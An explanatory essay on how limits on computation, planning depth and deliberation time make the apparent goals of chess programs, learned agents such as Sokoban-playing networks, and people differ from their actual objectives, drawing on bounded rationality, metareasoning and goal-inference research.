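# How computation and time budgets shape the apparent goals of learned agents

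## What apparent goals and computation budgets are

An agent's apparent goal is the goal an observer would infer from its behaviour. A budget is a limit on the resources, such as time or search steps, that the agent has for choosing and carrying out its actions. A tight budget can make the apparent goal misleading. Suppose a simple chess program gets one second per move, on hardware so slow that it can only examine its own possible moves in that time, and none of the opponent's replies. If its queen can capture a pawn defended by another pawn, the program takes the pawn and loses the queen, because its search ends before the recapture. An observer who saw this repeatedly and ignored the time limit would say that the program values pawns above winning. With ten seconds per move, the same program would not take the pawn.

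*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed scoring a position by adding up the values of each side's pieces and taking the difference. A queen is worth about 9 points, a pawn 1 and the king 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Suppose a queen can capture a defended pawn. A program that looks one move deep captures it, because the capture gains 1 point and a quiet move gains 0. A program that uses the same scoring rule but also considers the reply assumes that the opponent will lower the score as far as possible, so it values the capture at 1 − 9 = −8.

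Shannon warned that such scores mean little in the middle of an exchange. Chess programs therefore keep searching until the position is quiet before they score it, as Netlib's *Quiescence Searching* explains, and a modern engine would avoid this trap even with one second to search. But every engine still has limits. Shannon estimated that a full analysis of the opening position involves 10^120 variations, which would take a machine checking one per microsecond more than 10^90 years.

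### Objectives, rewards and apparent goals

A learned agent is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its policy maps situations to actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Reward is the score that the training process gives to behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to earn more of it. The agent's objective, if it has one, is distinct from reward. It is what the agent's own decision process selects for.

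*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions. The "base objective" is the criterion that training uses to select a system, and the "mesa-objective" is the criterion that the trained system itself uses to select its outputs. The "behavioral objective" is the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimize, defined as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) would recover. The apparent goal is a looser version of the behavioral objective, since a real observer infers imperfectly and may overlook the system's time limit.

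A system can appear to have a goal without searching for ways to achieve it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and one could describe that as its goal, but nothing inside the cap searches for ways to hold water. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a trained network may also perform no internal search, in which case it has no mesa-objective.

A learned agent may also have more than one apparent goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained on mazes that always had cheese in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the empty corner in others. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Straight-line distance to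 the cheese mattered even after accounting for walking distance, so seeing cheese close by seemed to trigger the network to pursue it.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. But the gain in accuracy is moderate, and a single objective that weighed the cheese against the corner by distance might produce much the same behavior. On either reading, "it wants the cheese" is a wrong summary. The network's apparent goal also changed from maze to maze, even though it runs the same fixed computation for every move. A change in apparent goal alone is therefore poor evidence that the computation budget has changed.

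### Kinds of budget

The most familiar budget is time per decision, such as the time on a chess clock or the few hundred milliseconds a car has before it must brake. A budget can also be measured in search steps, the positions or plans that an agent examines before it acts. A faster computer fits more steps into the same second, so two programs with equal time can search very different amounts. Language models also have a budget of reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes while working towards an answer.

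A budget of actions limits how many steps an agent can take, but not how much it can think before each one. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate grid mazes and stopped each attempt at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, to screen out runs in which the model was stuck moving back and forth between squares. If the shortest route takes 20 steps, the model has 30. Each step in the wrong direction uses two, one out and one back, so five such errors use up the 10 extra steps. After a sixth, the model can't reach the goal within the budget, however carefully it thinks about every remaining step.

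A training budget is a limit on what can be used during learning, such as the number of practice games or the computation for adjusting the network. It affects the policy itself, so giving the agent more time to choose an action may not undo its effects.

The limit can come from outside the agent, as with a tournament clock, or from the agent's own decision process, which can stop early when it rates further computation as not worth the time. The study of such decisions is called metareasoning. The source of the limit affects what an experiment can show. An experimenter can lengthen the clock to relax an outside limit and observe what changes, but this may show nothing if the agent was never using all its time.

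Budgets can mislead an observer in two ways. In distortion, the behaviour suggests the wrong goal, as when the chess program seems to be trying to collect pawns. In masking, the behaviour does not reveal the goal at all. As an example of a very poor strategy, Shannon describes a program that numbers its legal moves and plays the first. Suppose a better program falls back on that rule whenever its time runs out. If its time always runs out, it will play the same way whether its designer built it to win or to lose. Arghal and colleagues raise a related concern about behavioural tests in general, which is that an agent that fails consistently may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Distortion and masking call for different remedies, because distortion leaves the observer confident in the wrong goal, while masking leaves the observer with no evidence of the goal or with the false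 impression that there is none.

### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

The idea that a theory of good choice should include the chooser's limits comes from economics. The standard model of the 1950s described a person who knows the options, ranks every outcome and computes which option leads to the best one. In 1955 Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out to replace it with a model of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He suggested that some of what economists treat as the environment lies "within the skin" of the organism, where limits on computation restrict choice much as limits on running speed do.

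Simon's chooser has an aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. An observer who saw the seller accept $16,000 might infer that the seller valued $16,000 and $25,000 equally. The seller would have preferred $25,000, but offers can arrive one at a time, and each needs an answer before the next. Simon also tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking only for lines that led to a clear win. Eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal sequences, but examining fewer than 100 was enough. The phrase "bounded rationality" does not appear in the article; Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace its first appearance to a book Simon published in 1957.

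Simon described how limited choosers might behave but not which limited chooser would be best. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian took up that question in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), starting with the problems in other standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent makes the best choice at every instant, which would require computation to take no time. A "calculatively rational" chess program eventually finds the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. Another standard requires the best sequence of computations for each move within the time limit, but working out which computations are best also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move itself.

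Bounded optimality compares whole programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program performs at least as well in its environment as any other program that its machine could run. The standard is attainable by definition, since some program must perform best. It also permits mistakes in particular situations. In chess, a test that would save the queen in one rare position might use up time in every other position, so the best program overall might omit it. An observer who saw the program play only that rare position would misjudge its objective.

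Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, carried this standard into psychology. Their view, resource rationality, is that a mind makes the best use of limited computation, counting the cost of thinking as well as the value of the outcome. For a single decision, the best mental procedure h* is

h* = argmax over h in H_B of { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }

H_B is the set of procedures the brain B can carry out, and u(result) is the utility of the judgment or decision a procedure produces. The cost depends on the time t_h the procedure takes, the mental resources ρ it ties up, and λ, the value of what those resources could have done elsewhere in that time. Both expectations depend on the environment and on what the person knows at the start.

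Suppose a quick glance at a chess position gives a 50% chance of winning, with a penalty of 1 percentage point for the thinking it takes, while a longer look gives 58% with a penalty of 10. The glance is better, 49 to 48. If the penalty for the longer look were halved, the longer look would be better, 53 to 49. The player wants to win just as much in both cases, but the procedure changes, and the move that a spectator sees may change too. A hard budget fits the same formula. Lieder and Griffiths treat a fixed cap on the number of mental samples as the special case in which every permitted procedure has the same penalty.

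On their account, evolution and learning have already mostly solved this equation and left people with simple rules that take little computation, so they do not suppose that people solve it in their heads.

### The objection that anything can look optimal

The formula's second term is a weak point. If it subtracts more than the 8 points that examining one reply would save, throwing away the queen becomes the chess program's resource-rational choice. A theorist who can choose the limits and penalties after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour count as resource-rational.

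In a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs observed that the limit is time in models of decision-making, storage in models of memory, and the effort of communicating in models of language. They argued that without a rule for what counts as a limit, theories of different domains share little, and the approach risks overfitting and "just-so" stories. They would use one limit everywhere, the amount of information that a mental channel can carry. Davis argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that showing a bias is optimal under certain assumed costs may justify the behaviour, but doesn't explain how anyone came to develop it.

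Lieder and Griffiths replied that there are different kinds of limits, since a shortage of time differs from a small working memory. They also denied that theorists can choose whatever limits they like. They argued that modellers should measure the limits independently, for instance by testing processing speed, and should judge a model with fitted limits by how well it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. They conceded that such measurement is hard and that the resulting uncertainty can make the models difficult to refute in practice. They described resource rationality as a method for finding hypotheses, and said its successes could not prove that people are rational.

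The reply is a good rule for modellers, but how convincing it is depends on how often they follow it. They have less excuse for ignoring it when they study machines, because an experimenter can count or cap a program's search steps, which nobody can do with a person's thoughts. But experimenters still can't observe the penalty that a learned agent implicitly puts on one more step, so modellers remain free to pick a convenient number for it.

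### The Boltzmann model of imperfect choice

Observers who infer goals from behaviour need some account of error, or a single slip would refute every correct guess. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(b))

Q(a) is the value of action a to the agent, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β, which is zero or more, sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If two options are worth 2 and 1, the agent picks each half the time at β = 0, but picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. Multiplying both values by ten and dividing β by ten leaves these percentages unchanged, so choices alone cannot show whether an agent has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a mild preference and chooses carefully.

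A low β is a poor stand-in for a small budget, because Boltzmann errors scatter around the right answer, while a search that stops too soon can make the same mistake every time. In the chess example, taking the pawn is worth −8 once the recapture is counted, and a quiet move is worth 0. At β = 1, the model gives the capture a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Lowering β raises that probability, but never above one half, because the model cannot make the worse of two options the more likely one. The program, however, captures every time. An observer who trusts the model must therefore drop the assumption that the program was trying to keep its queen, and correct arithmetic then leads to the conclusion that it was trying to collect pawns.

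### Predicting more capable systems

Forecasts of what a stronger AI system will do have to rely largely on the behaviour of weaker ones. The UK AI Security Institute treats this as an open problem in its Alignment Project, which funds research on controlling and aligning AI. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda for the project, covers the problem under the heading of bounded rationality. It describes current best guesses as coming from extrapolating from existing models, or from calculating the optimal strategies of agents with either unlimited computation or specified computational limits. It also raises the question of whether other approaches, perhaps from behavioural economics, would predict meaningfully different behaviour.

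Extrapolation is the method most vulnerable to budget effects. Someone who had concluded that the one-second chess program aims to collect pawns would expect a faster machine to collect more of them, but the faster machine would decline the first pawn it was offered. The model of unlimited computation makes the opposite error, predicting flawless chess that neither machine can play. Masking is worse for the forecaster than either error, because an objective that a weak system never had enough computation to plan for may have left no trace in the behavior on which the forecast is based.

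## How short planning makes an agent seem to want something else

Most chess programs, and many other planning agents, choose actions by depth-limited search. The agent lists every action it could take now, then every action it could take after each of those, and so on for a fixed number of steps, its planning depth. It scores the states at the end of these sequences with a rough estimate of how good they are. It then picks the sequence with the highest total, takes only the first action, and starts again from the state it reaches. In symbols:

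V_0(s) = h(s)

V_d(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + V_{d−1}(s′) }

Here d is the planning depth, h(s) is the rough estimate for state s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state, and s′ is the next state. On the opponent's turn, a game program takes the minimum instead of the maximum.

The computation budget limits how many steps ahead an agent can plan. A chess position offers about thirty moves, so a program without shortcuts examines 30^4 = 810,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and thirty times as many to look five ahead. Running it on a machine ten times faster would not add even one move. As the budget grows, the agent's choice may therefore stay the same for a long time, then change abruptly when the agent can plan one step further.

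If no sequence of actions within the planning depth reaches a real reward, the agent can only compare rough estimates, and it appears to pursue whatever raises them. For most of a chess game, checkmate is too far ahead for the search to reach, so a program with Shannon's scoring rule chooses moves by counting pieces. For any one of these moves, it is fair to call collecting pieces the program's real objective, since the search selects for that. But the program will give up its queen for checkmate once checkmate is within range, so this description predicts its play only until then.

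### A corridor with two exits

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor. An exit two steps to its left is worth 4, and an exit six steps to its right is worth 10. There is no penalty for steps, and the run ends when the agent leaves. The rough estimate for every other square is 0, so an exit beyond the planning depth does not affect the agent's choice. Between equally good routes, the agent takes the shorter one.

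| Planning depth | Value found to the left | Value found to the right | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | random |
| 2 to 5 | 4 | 0 | left |
| 6 or more | 4 | 10 | right |

At depth 1, the agent moves at random until it is next to an exit, then takes that exit. It leaves by the left exit five times in six because it starts so close to it. An observer who counted how often the agent used each exit would find a strong preference for the left, but the starting position accounts for almost all of that preference.

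*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an "effective planning window" as the smallest look-ahead that makes all the agent's choices optimal. In the corridor, this window is six.

Short planning is only one explanation of the left turn. An agent that searches the whole corridor would also go left if its objective valued the left exit more, at 12 against 10, say. So would an agent that values the exits at 4 and 10 and searches the whole corridor, but discounts later rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The left exit is then worth 4γ² and the right exit 10γ⁶, and the agent goes left when

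4γ² > 10γ⁶, so γ⁴ < 0.4, so γ < 0.795 (approximately).

At γ = 0.7, the left exit is worth 1.96 and the right exit 1.18, so the agent goes left. At γ = 0.9, they are worth 3.24 and 5.31, so it goes right. Seeing the agent turn left once isn't enough to tell which of the three explanations is correct, but other tests can distinguish them. For example, raising the reward at the right exit to 100 would make an agent with γ = 0.7 go right, but no reward there would change the choice of an agent that looks only five steps ahead.

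Judging a goal only by how well it predicts behaviour makes the problem worse. The essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water, whose path is better predicted by "it wants to be in the trap" than by "it wants sugar". By the same standard, a chess player who loses most games seems to be trying to lose. The essay proposes attaching constraints to the goal, such as the number of positions the player can examine per move. This removes the absurd conclusions, but it also gives the observer more explanations to choose from. For example, an agent that values the right exit more but looks only five steps ahead would make the left turn, and so would one that values the left exit more and looks all the way, so both explanations fit the turn exactly as well.

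Discounting can also hide a difference between objectives. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that pursued only reward with one that also valued gaining information. In two tasks that required several observations, the planners behaved identically at discount factors of γ = 0.9 and 0.95, making about two observations in one task and six in the other. At γ = 0.99, the planner that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. With heavier discounting, the benefit of an observation came too late to affect the choice.

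A longer horizon doesn't always settle the choice either. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a study of energy planning, compares two example investments. The cost of one rises steadily, while the cost of the other swings above and below the same rising line. Which looks cheaper depends on the model's final year. Without discounting, the answer keeps alternating however long the horizon is. With a discount rate of 3% a year, it stops changing once the horizon reaches about 17 years. An agent that makes the same choice at two planning depths might therefore choose differently at a third.

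### The horizon effect in game programs

In 1973 the computer scientist Hans Berliner used the term "horizon effect" for errors a game program makes because its search stops just before an important change. A chess program makes this kind of error when it takes a defended pawn with its queen because its search stops before the recapture. A stranger kind occurs when the search does find a coming loss, and the program chooses moves that delay the loss until it lies beyond the end of the search.

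Suppose the opponent has trapped the program's bishop, worth 3 points, and will capture it within the planning depth. The program can push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen, and the opponent's best reply is to take the pawn. Those two moves delay the bishop's capture beyond the planning depth. The search now finds a loss of 1 point instead of 3, so the program gives up the pawn. The opponent still captures the bishop, bringing the total loss to 4 points. If the program has another pawn to sacrifice, it may do the same again.

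The program gave up its pawns because its scoring rule counts material, but an observer would conclude that it places no value on them. That apparent goal is nearly the opposite of what the search selects for.

Continuing the search until the captures end prevents many of these mistakes, but it helps less against slow threats. A pawn with no enemy pawns in its way may need many quiet moves to reach the far side of the board and become a queen. People playing against chess programs have exploited this by playing cautiously for advantages that grow too slowly to show up within the moves the program searches.

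### When a short horizon is the better choice

So far, short planning has been a drawback caused by limited computation. It can also be the better policy when the agent's model of the world is poor. Suppose the corridor agent has learned its map from a few walks, and each step of a remembered route has only a 75% chance of being right. The left exit is then worth 4 × 0.75² = 2.25 and the right exit 10 × 0.75⁶ = 1.78. The agent should go left, because each step multiplies an exit's value by 0.75, just as a discount factor would.

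In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found a less obvious reason, overfitting. They separated the discount factor that defines success in the task, γ_eval, from the one the agent plans with, γ. They treat γ as a planning horizon because planners commonly convert it into a depth of 1/(1 − γ) steps. At the corridor's threshold of 0.795, the depth is about 4.9 steps, just short of the right exit.

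With γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies become optimal in some possible world with those rewards. With ten states and two actions, the number of candidates grows from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 policies in all. When the agent has little data, a larger set of candidates makes it more likely that a bad policy will look best by luck. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by planning this way is at most

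(γ_eval − γ)·R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²)·√( log(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / 2n )

R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π_γ| is the number of candidate policies, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term accounts for the loss from looking less far ahead than the task requires, and it is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second term accounts for the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate γ, which rises as data accumulates.

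A bound only gives the worst case, so they also ran experiments. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short trajectories of experience. The best planning γ averaged below 0.65 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the number of candidate policies seems to grow gradually with γ, so adjusting γ is a practical way to control that number.

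Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when computation was limited. They used a planner called UCT, which estimates the value of actions by simulating trajectories from the current state, and gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward at each budget, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. A small budget can thus justify a short horizon even when the planner could run a few long simulations, because so few would give unreliable estimates.

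This advantage depends on the model being wrong. With an accurate model and exact planning, a shorter horizon can't improve the result, and *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards and of the environment's dynamics that limit the loss from planning less far ahead. An observer therefore can't assume that a short-sighted agent would look further ahead if it had more computing time. Its designer may have shortened the horizon on purpose, and the agent might need better data rather than more time.

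### Pruning and planning depth in people

People also cut their planning short. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used a phone puzzle in which players trace a path through a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. Always moving to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where players may have to plan up to eight gems ahead. Players can adjust how deeply they plan, but someone who got stuck might seem to have wanted the nearest gem more than a solution.

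An agent can also shorten its planning by no longer evaluating a plan once it runs into a large loss. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people do this. Their 46 volunteers learned a map of six states with two possible moves from each. Most moves gained 20 or 140 pence or lost 20, but a few carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the volunteer's group. In each round, the volunteer had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible.

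In the group with losses of 140, there was always a route that avoided the large loss and was as good as any route through it, so ignoring everything beyond the loss cost no money. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes went through the loss to reach a gain of 140. Volunteers still ignored what lay beyond the loss, and they did so at least as much when it cost them money.

The length of the problem also affected whether volunteers accepted a loss. In one three-move problem, they accepted a loss of 70 and collected the gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. An observer who saw only the longer problem would probably conclude that the volunteers hated losing money.

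That observer would have a serious case, because someone who ignores a gain of 140 behind a loss of 100 chooses just like someone who considers both but feels the loss as 240. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models of both kinds. Volunteers did weigh large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, but allowing for this did not remove the evidence of pruning. Allowing for a general tendency to stop planning early, which works like discounting in their model, did not remove it either. The estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves for 40 of the 46 volunteers.

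The best model matched 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that searched every sequence to the end, but it needed more than pruning to do so. One state usually led to a gain of 140, and volunteers still moved there about 40% of the time on their last move, when they could no longer collect that gain. This cost them 20 pence when the other button would have earned them 20. Planning depth cannot explain this mistake, because looking one step ahead was enough to avoid it. In the model, the mistake comes from an attraction that the state had acquired from earlier rewards.

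Resource rationality predicts that people will prune less when pruning costs them more, so it does not easily explain why the volunteers kept pruning when it lost them money. A defender could reply that the reflex saves effort over a lifetime of decisions, even though it loses money in this task. That may be right, but the experiment collected no data on the volunteers' lives outside the task.

Practice changes planning depth as well. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board. Their model of a player scores positions by simple features, such as pieces already in line, and searches the most promising continuations first. It also overlooks features at random, as an inattentive person might. From each player's moves, the researchers estimated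 how far ahead the player planned, how often they overlooked something, and how accurately they scored positions.

Thirty people played over five sessions. They planned about a quarter of a move deeper with each session and overlooked less, but they scored positions slightly less accurately. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. So the players chose better moves even though they didn't get better at scoring positions, much as a chess program improves when it searches deeper with the same piece values. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, however, both planning depth and scoring accuracy rose with practice.

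In a check of the depth measure, another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated planning depth was about 0.6 of a move greater at 20 seconds than at 5. Playing strength did not improve, apparently because people overlooked more features when they had more time. The trend in depth is more trustworthy than its absolute level. The main model estimates that players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report, and a version that stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change gives lower estimates.

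Newcomers to a game probably look less far ahead than experts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of people facing an unfamiliar game with a model of experts that searches about five moves deep, a setting taken from van Opheusden and colleagues' data.

### Networks that learn to plan in Sokoban

In all these cases, either a programmer wrote the search or a psychologist inferred it. A trained network may have no hand-written search procedure, but extra computation can still change its choices in a similar way. The best-studied such networks play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

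Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban using only reward, with no simulator of the game or search algorithm. The networks are recurrent, meaning they carry information from one step to the next, and they run the same layers several times before each move. The best design solved 99% of ordinary test levels. The researchers then blocked the trained networks' moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the networks more computation on an unchanged puzzle. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

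*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly what the extra steps change. The researchers trained a network of the same design, with a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, less 0.1 per step. Six blocked steps, which they call thinking steps, raised its success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the network solved only with the six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them, and this could block the rest of the solution.

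As in the corridor example, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further off. Someone who watched only the failures would say that the network wants to get a box onto a target as soon as possible. With six more steps of computation and the same weights, the network waits and finishes the level. The contrast is strong partly because it comes from levels where the extra steps determined whether the network succeeded, which they did not on most levels.

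The network also sometimes walks in a circle, returning to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this gives it extra time to plan. Because each step reduces the reward, the circling looks like confusion, or perhaps a preference for wandering. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push is most dangerous. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles.

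They also gave the network the same number of thinking steps just as it was about to circle, in place of the circling. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had without the intervention for 30 steps or more. When they trained new versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, standing still replaced much of the circling. These results are good evidence that most of the circling gives the network more time to compute, though some of it may be accidental. The network also circles until time runs out after it has made a level unsolvable, so the same behaviour can have a quite different cause.

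Behaviour alone does not show that the extra computation goes into a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of this type using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from its internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They were much more accurate than probes given only the picture of the board, which suggests that the network had computed this information itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a route for each box.

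In one example, the decoded route first followed a short path that looked good but could not work, then changed to a longer one. A network forced to act before that change would have seemed to prefer the short path. Bush and colleagues also steered the network by altering these internal plans. They found that the plans emerged in training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation.

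Taufeeque and colleagues tested the causal link on harder levels by editing the network's activity to change the direction planned for a box. The network's action changed to match about 49% of the time. Many of the failures came from edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it would obviously get stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%. They also found that decoded plans were worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster during circles than at other times.

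It is less certain how the network forms its plans. Bush and colleagues describe a process that resembles search, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect, with low confidence, that their network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for an internal record of each plan's value but did not find one. A decoded plan shows where the network will push the boxes, but without that record it is hard to say why the network follows one plan rather than another.

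## How agents decide when to stop thinking

The Sokoban network gets extra computation by walking in circles, and each step slightly reduces its reward. Other agents can also influence how long they think, and for them a better choice has to be worth the extra thinking needed to find it.

Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) sets out a theory of metareasoning, the process of deciding what to compute and when to stop. It treats each computation, such as simulating one line of play, as an action that takes time and is useful only if it leads to a better choice afterwards. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the loss from the time the computation takes. The agent performs whichever computation has the highest value, and it stops and acts when no computation has a value above zero.

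Liu's (1999) *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book on the subject, gives two reasons not to compute. The time lost may outweigh the gain, or the computation may be unable to change the decision. A chess player with only one legal move gains nothing by studying it, however important the game is.

### An agent that always takes the safe option

Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is worth either 8 or 0 with equal chance. One computation would reveal which. Without it, B is worth 4 on average, so the agent takes A and gets 5. With it, the agent takes B when B is worth 8 and A otherwise, which gives an average of

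½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5

The computation therefore raises the agent's expected payoff from 5 to 6.5, a gain of 1.5 before subtracting the penalty for computing. If the penalty is 1, the agent thinks and then picks B half the time. If the penalty is 2, thinking would leave the agent with 4.5 on average, so it always takes A immediately.

The payoffs and the agent's objective are the same in both cases. Even an agent indifferent to risk would take a certain 5 over a gamble worth 4 on average. The choices therefore don't show that the agent with the higher penalty for thinking dislikes B or dislikes risk, although someone who saw only the choices would probably say so.

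The agent with the lower penalty for thinking can also mislead an observer. It picks the better option every time, but B's value changes from round to round and the observer can't see this. An observer who sees an even split between A and B and applies the Boltzmann model would infer that the agent values them equally.

### Why exact metareasoning is too expensive

The example has only one possible computation. With several, the value of one computation can depend on which others the agent would do next, and that depends on what the first one reveals. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, write the whole problem as a decision process over beliefs. The agent starts with some beliefs about its options. Each computation costs c and updates those beliefs. When the agent stops, it takes the option that looks best, so the expected value of a strategy for thinking is

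E[ max_i μ_i − c·N ]

N is the number of computations the agent performs, and μ_i is the expected value of option i at the moment it stops.

Solving this process exactly would give perfect metareasoning, but there are usually too many possible beliefs to do so. In one route-planning puzzle with only 17 locations, a player can be in more than four billion states of knowledge about the rewards, and working through them would take much longer than solving the puzzle. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources spent on metareasoning cannot be used for carrying out a solution.

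Hay and colleagues proved that the ideal strategy's expected number of computations is at most the gain from learning everything, divided by c. In the A-or-B example, this limit is 1.5/c, so doubling c halves it.

An agent with the best strategy for when to stop thinking uses, on average, no more computation than the decision is worth, but it can exceed that limit in a single decision. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, each equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the best strategy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. The results may alternate for a long time first, so an unlucky agent can look indecisive and use more computation than the decision was worth, even though it is following the best strategy.

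### Looking one computation ahead

The simplest approach is for the agent to treat the next computation as if it were the last, comparing stopping now with stopping after one more computation. This works well when each computation helps less than the one before, but the agent can stop too early when it would take several results to change its decision.

Suppose B is now worth 9 if two separate facts are both true and 0 otherwise. Each fact has an even chance of being true, and checking one reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. If the first fact turns out to be true, B is worth 4.5 on average, which is still less than A's 5. One check can't change the choice, so an agent that looks only one computation ahead takes A without checking anything. It would do better to check one fact, then check the other only if the first is true. It would then choose B a quarter of the time and gain 4 over A each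 time, so checking would add 1 to its reward on average and subtract 0.75.

Lowering the penalty for each check would not help the agent that looks one computation ahead. It calculates that a single check would gain it exactly nothing, so it will refuse to check if there is any penalty at all. An experimenter who lowered the penalty and saw no change might conclude that the agent really does prefer A.

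Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because the ideal strategy keeps thinking whenever the rule recommends a computation. Stopping too early can look like a strong preference. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who can run simulations of an approaching tornado before deciding which cities to evacuate. One simulation may not be reassuring enough to call off an evacuation, although two or more could be. A manager who looked only one simulation ahead might therefore order the evacuation immediately and seem unusually cautious.

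The one-step assumption can still be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called it untenable in general, but their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program with the same scoring rule while examining significantly fewer positions.

Callaway and colleagues instead had a program learn when to think. The benefit of thinking usually lies between the gain from one computation and the gain from learning everything. Their program estimates the benefit as a weighted average of such gains, subtracts a weighted penalty for computing, and finds good weights by trial and error. They tested it on a task in which an agent can collect up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes will occur. The program scored within about 5% of the ideal strategy at every penalty they tried. Where more than one piece of evidence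 was worth collecting, it beat the one-step rule by 20% on average.

### How closely people match the ideal strategy

People can't calculate the ideal strategy in their heads either, but they may have learned to approximate it. Psychologists tested this with the 17-location puzzle, in which participants guide a cartoon spider through three moves and collect points on the way. In the first experiment, each location held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants could click on locations to reveal their values before setting off, but each click took three seconds.

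The 95 participants scored 0.92 points per round less than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. This comparison is convincing because it needs no assumption about how much the participants minded waiting. Someone who hated waiting would click less and follow worse routes, and an observer who saw only the spider's path might think this person cared less about points.

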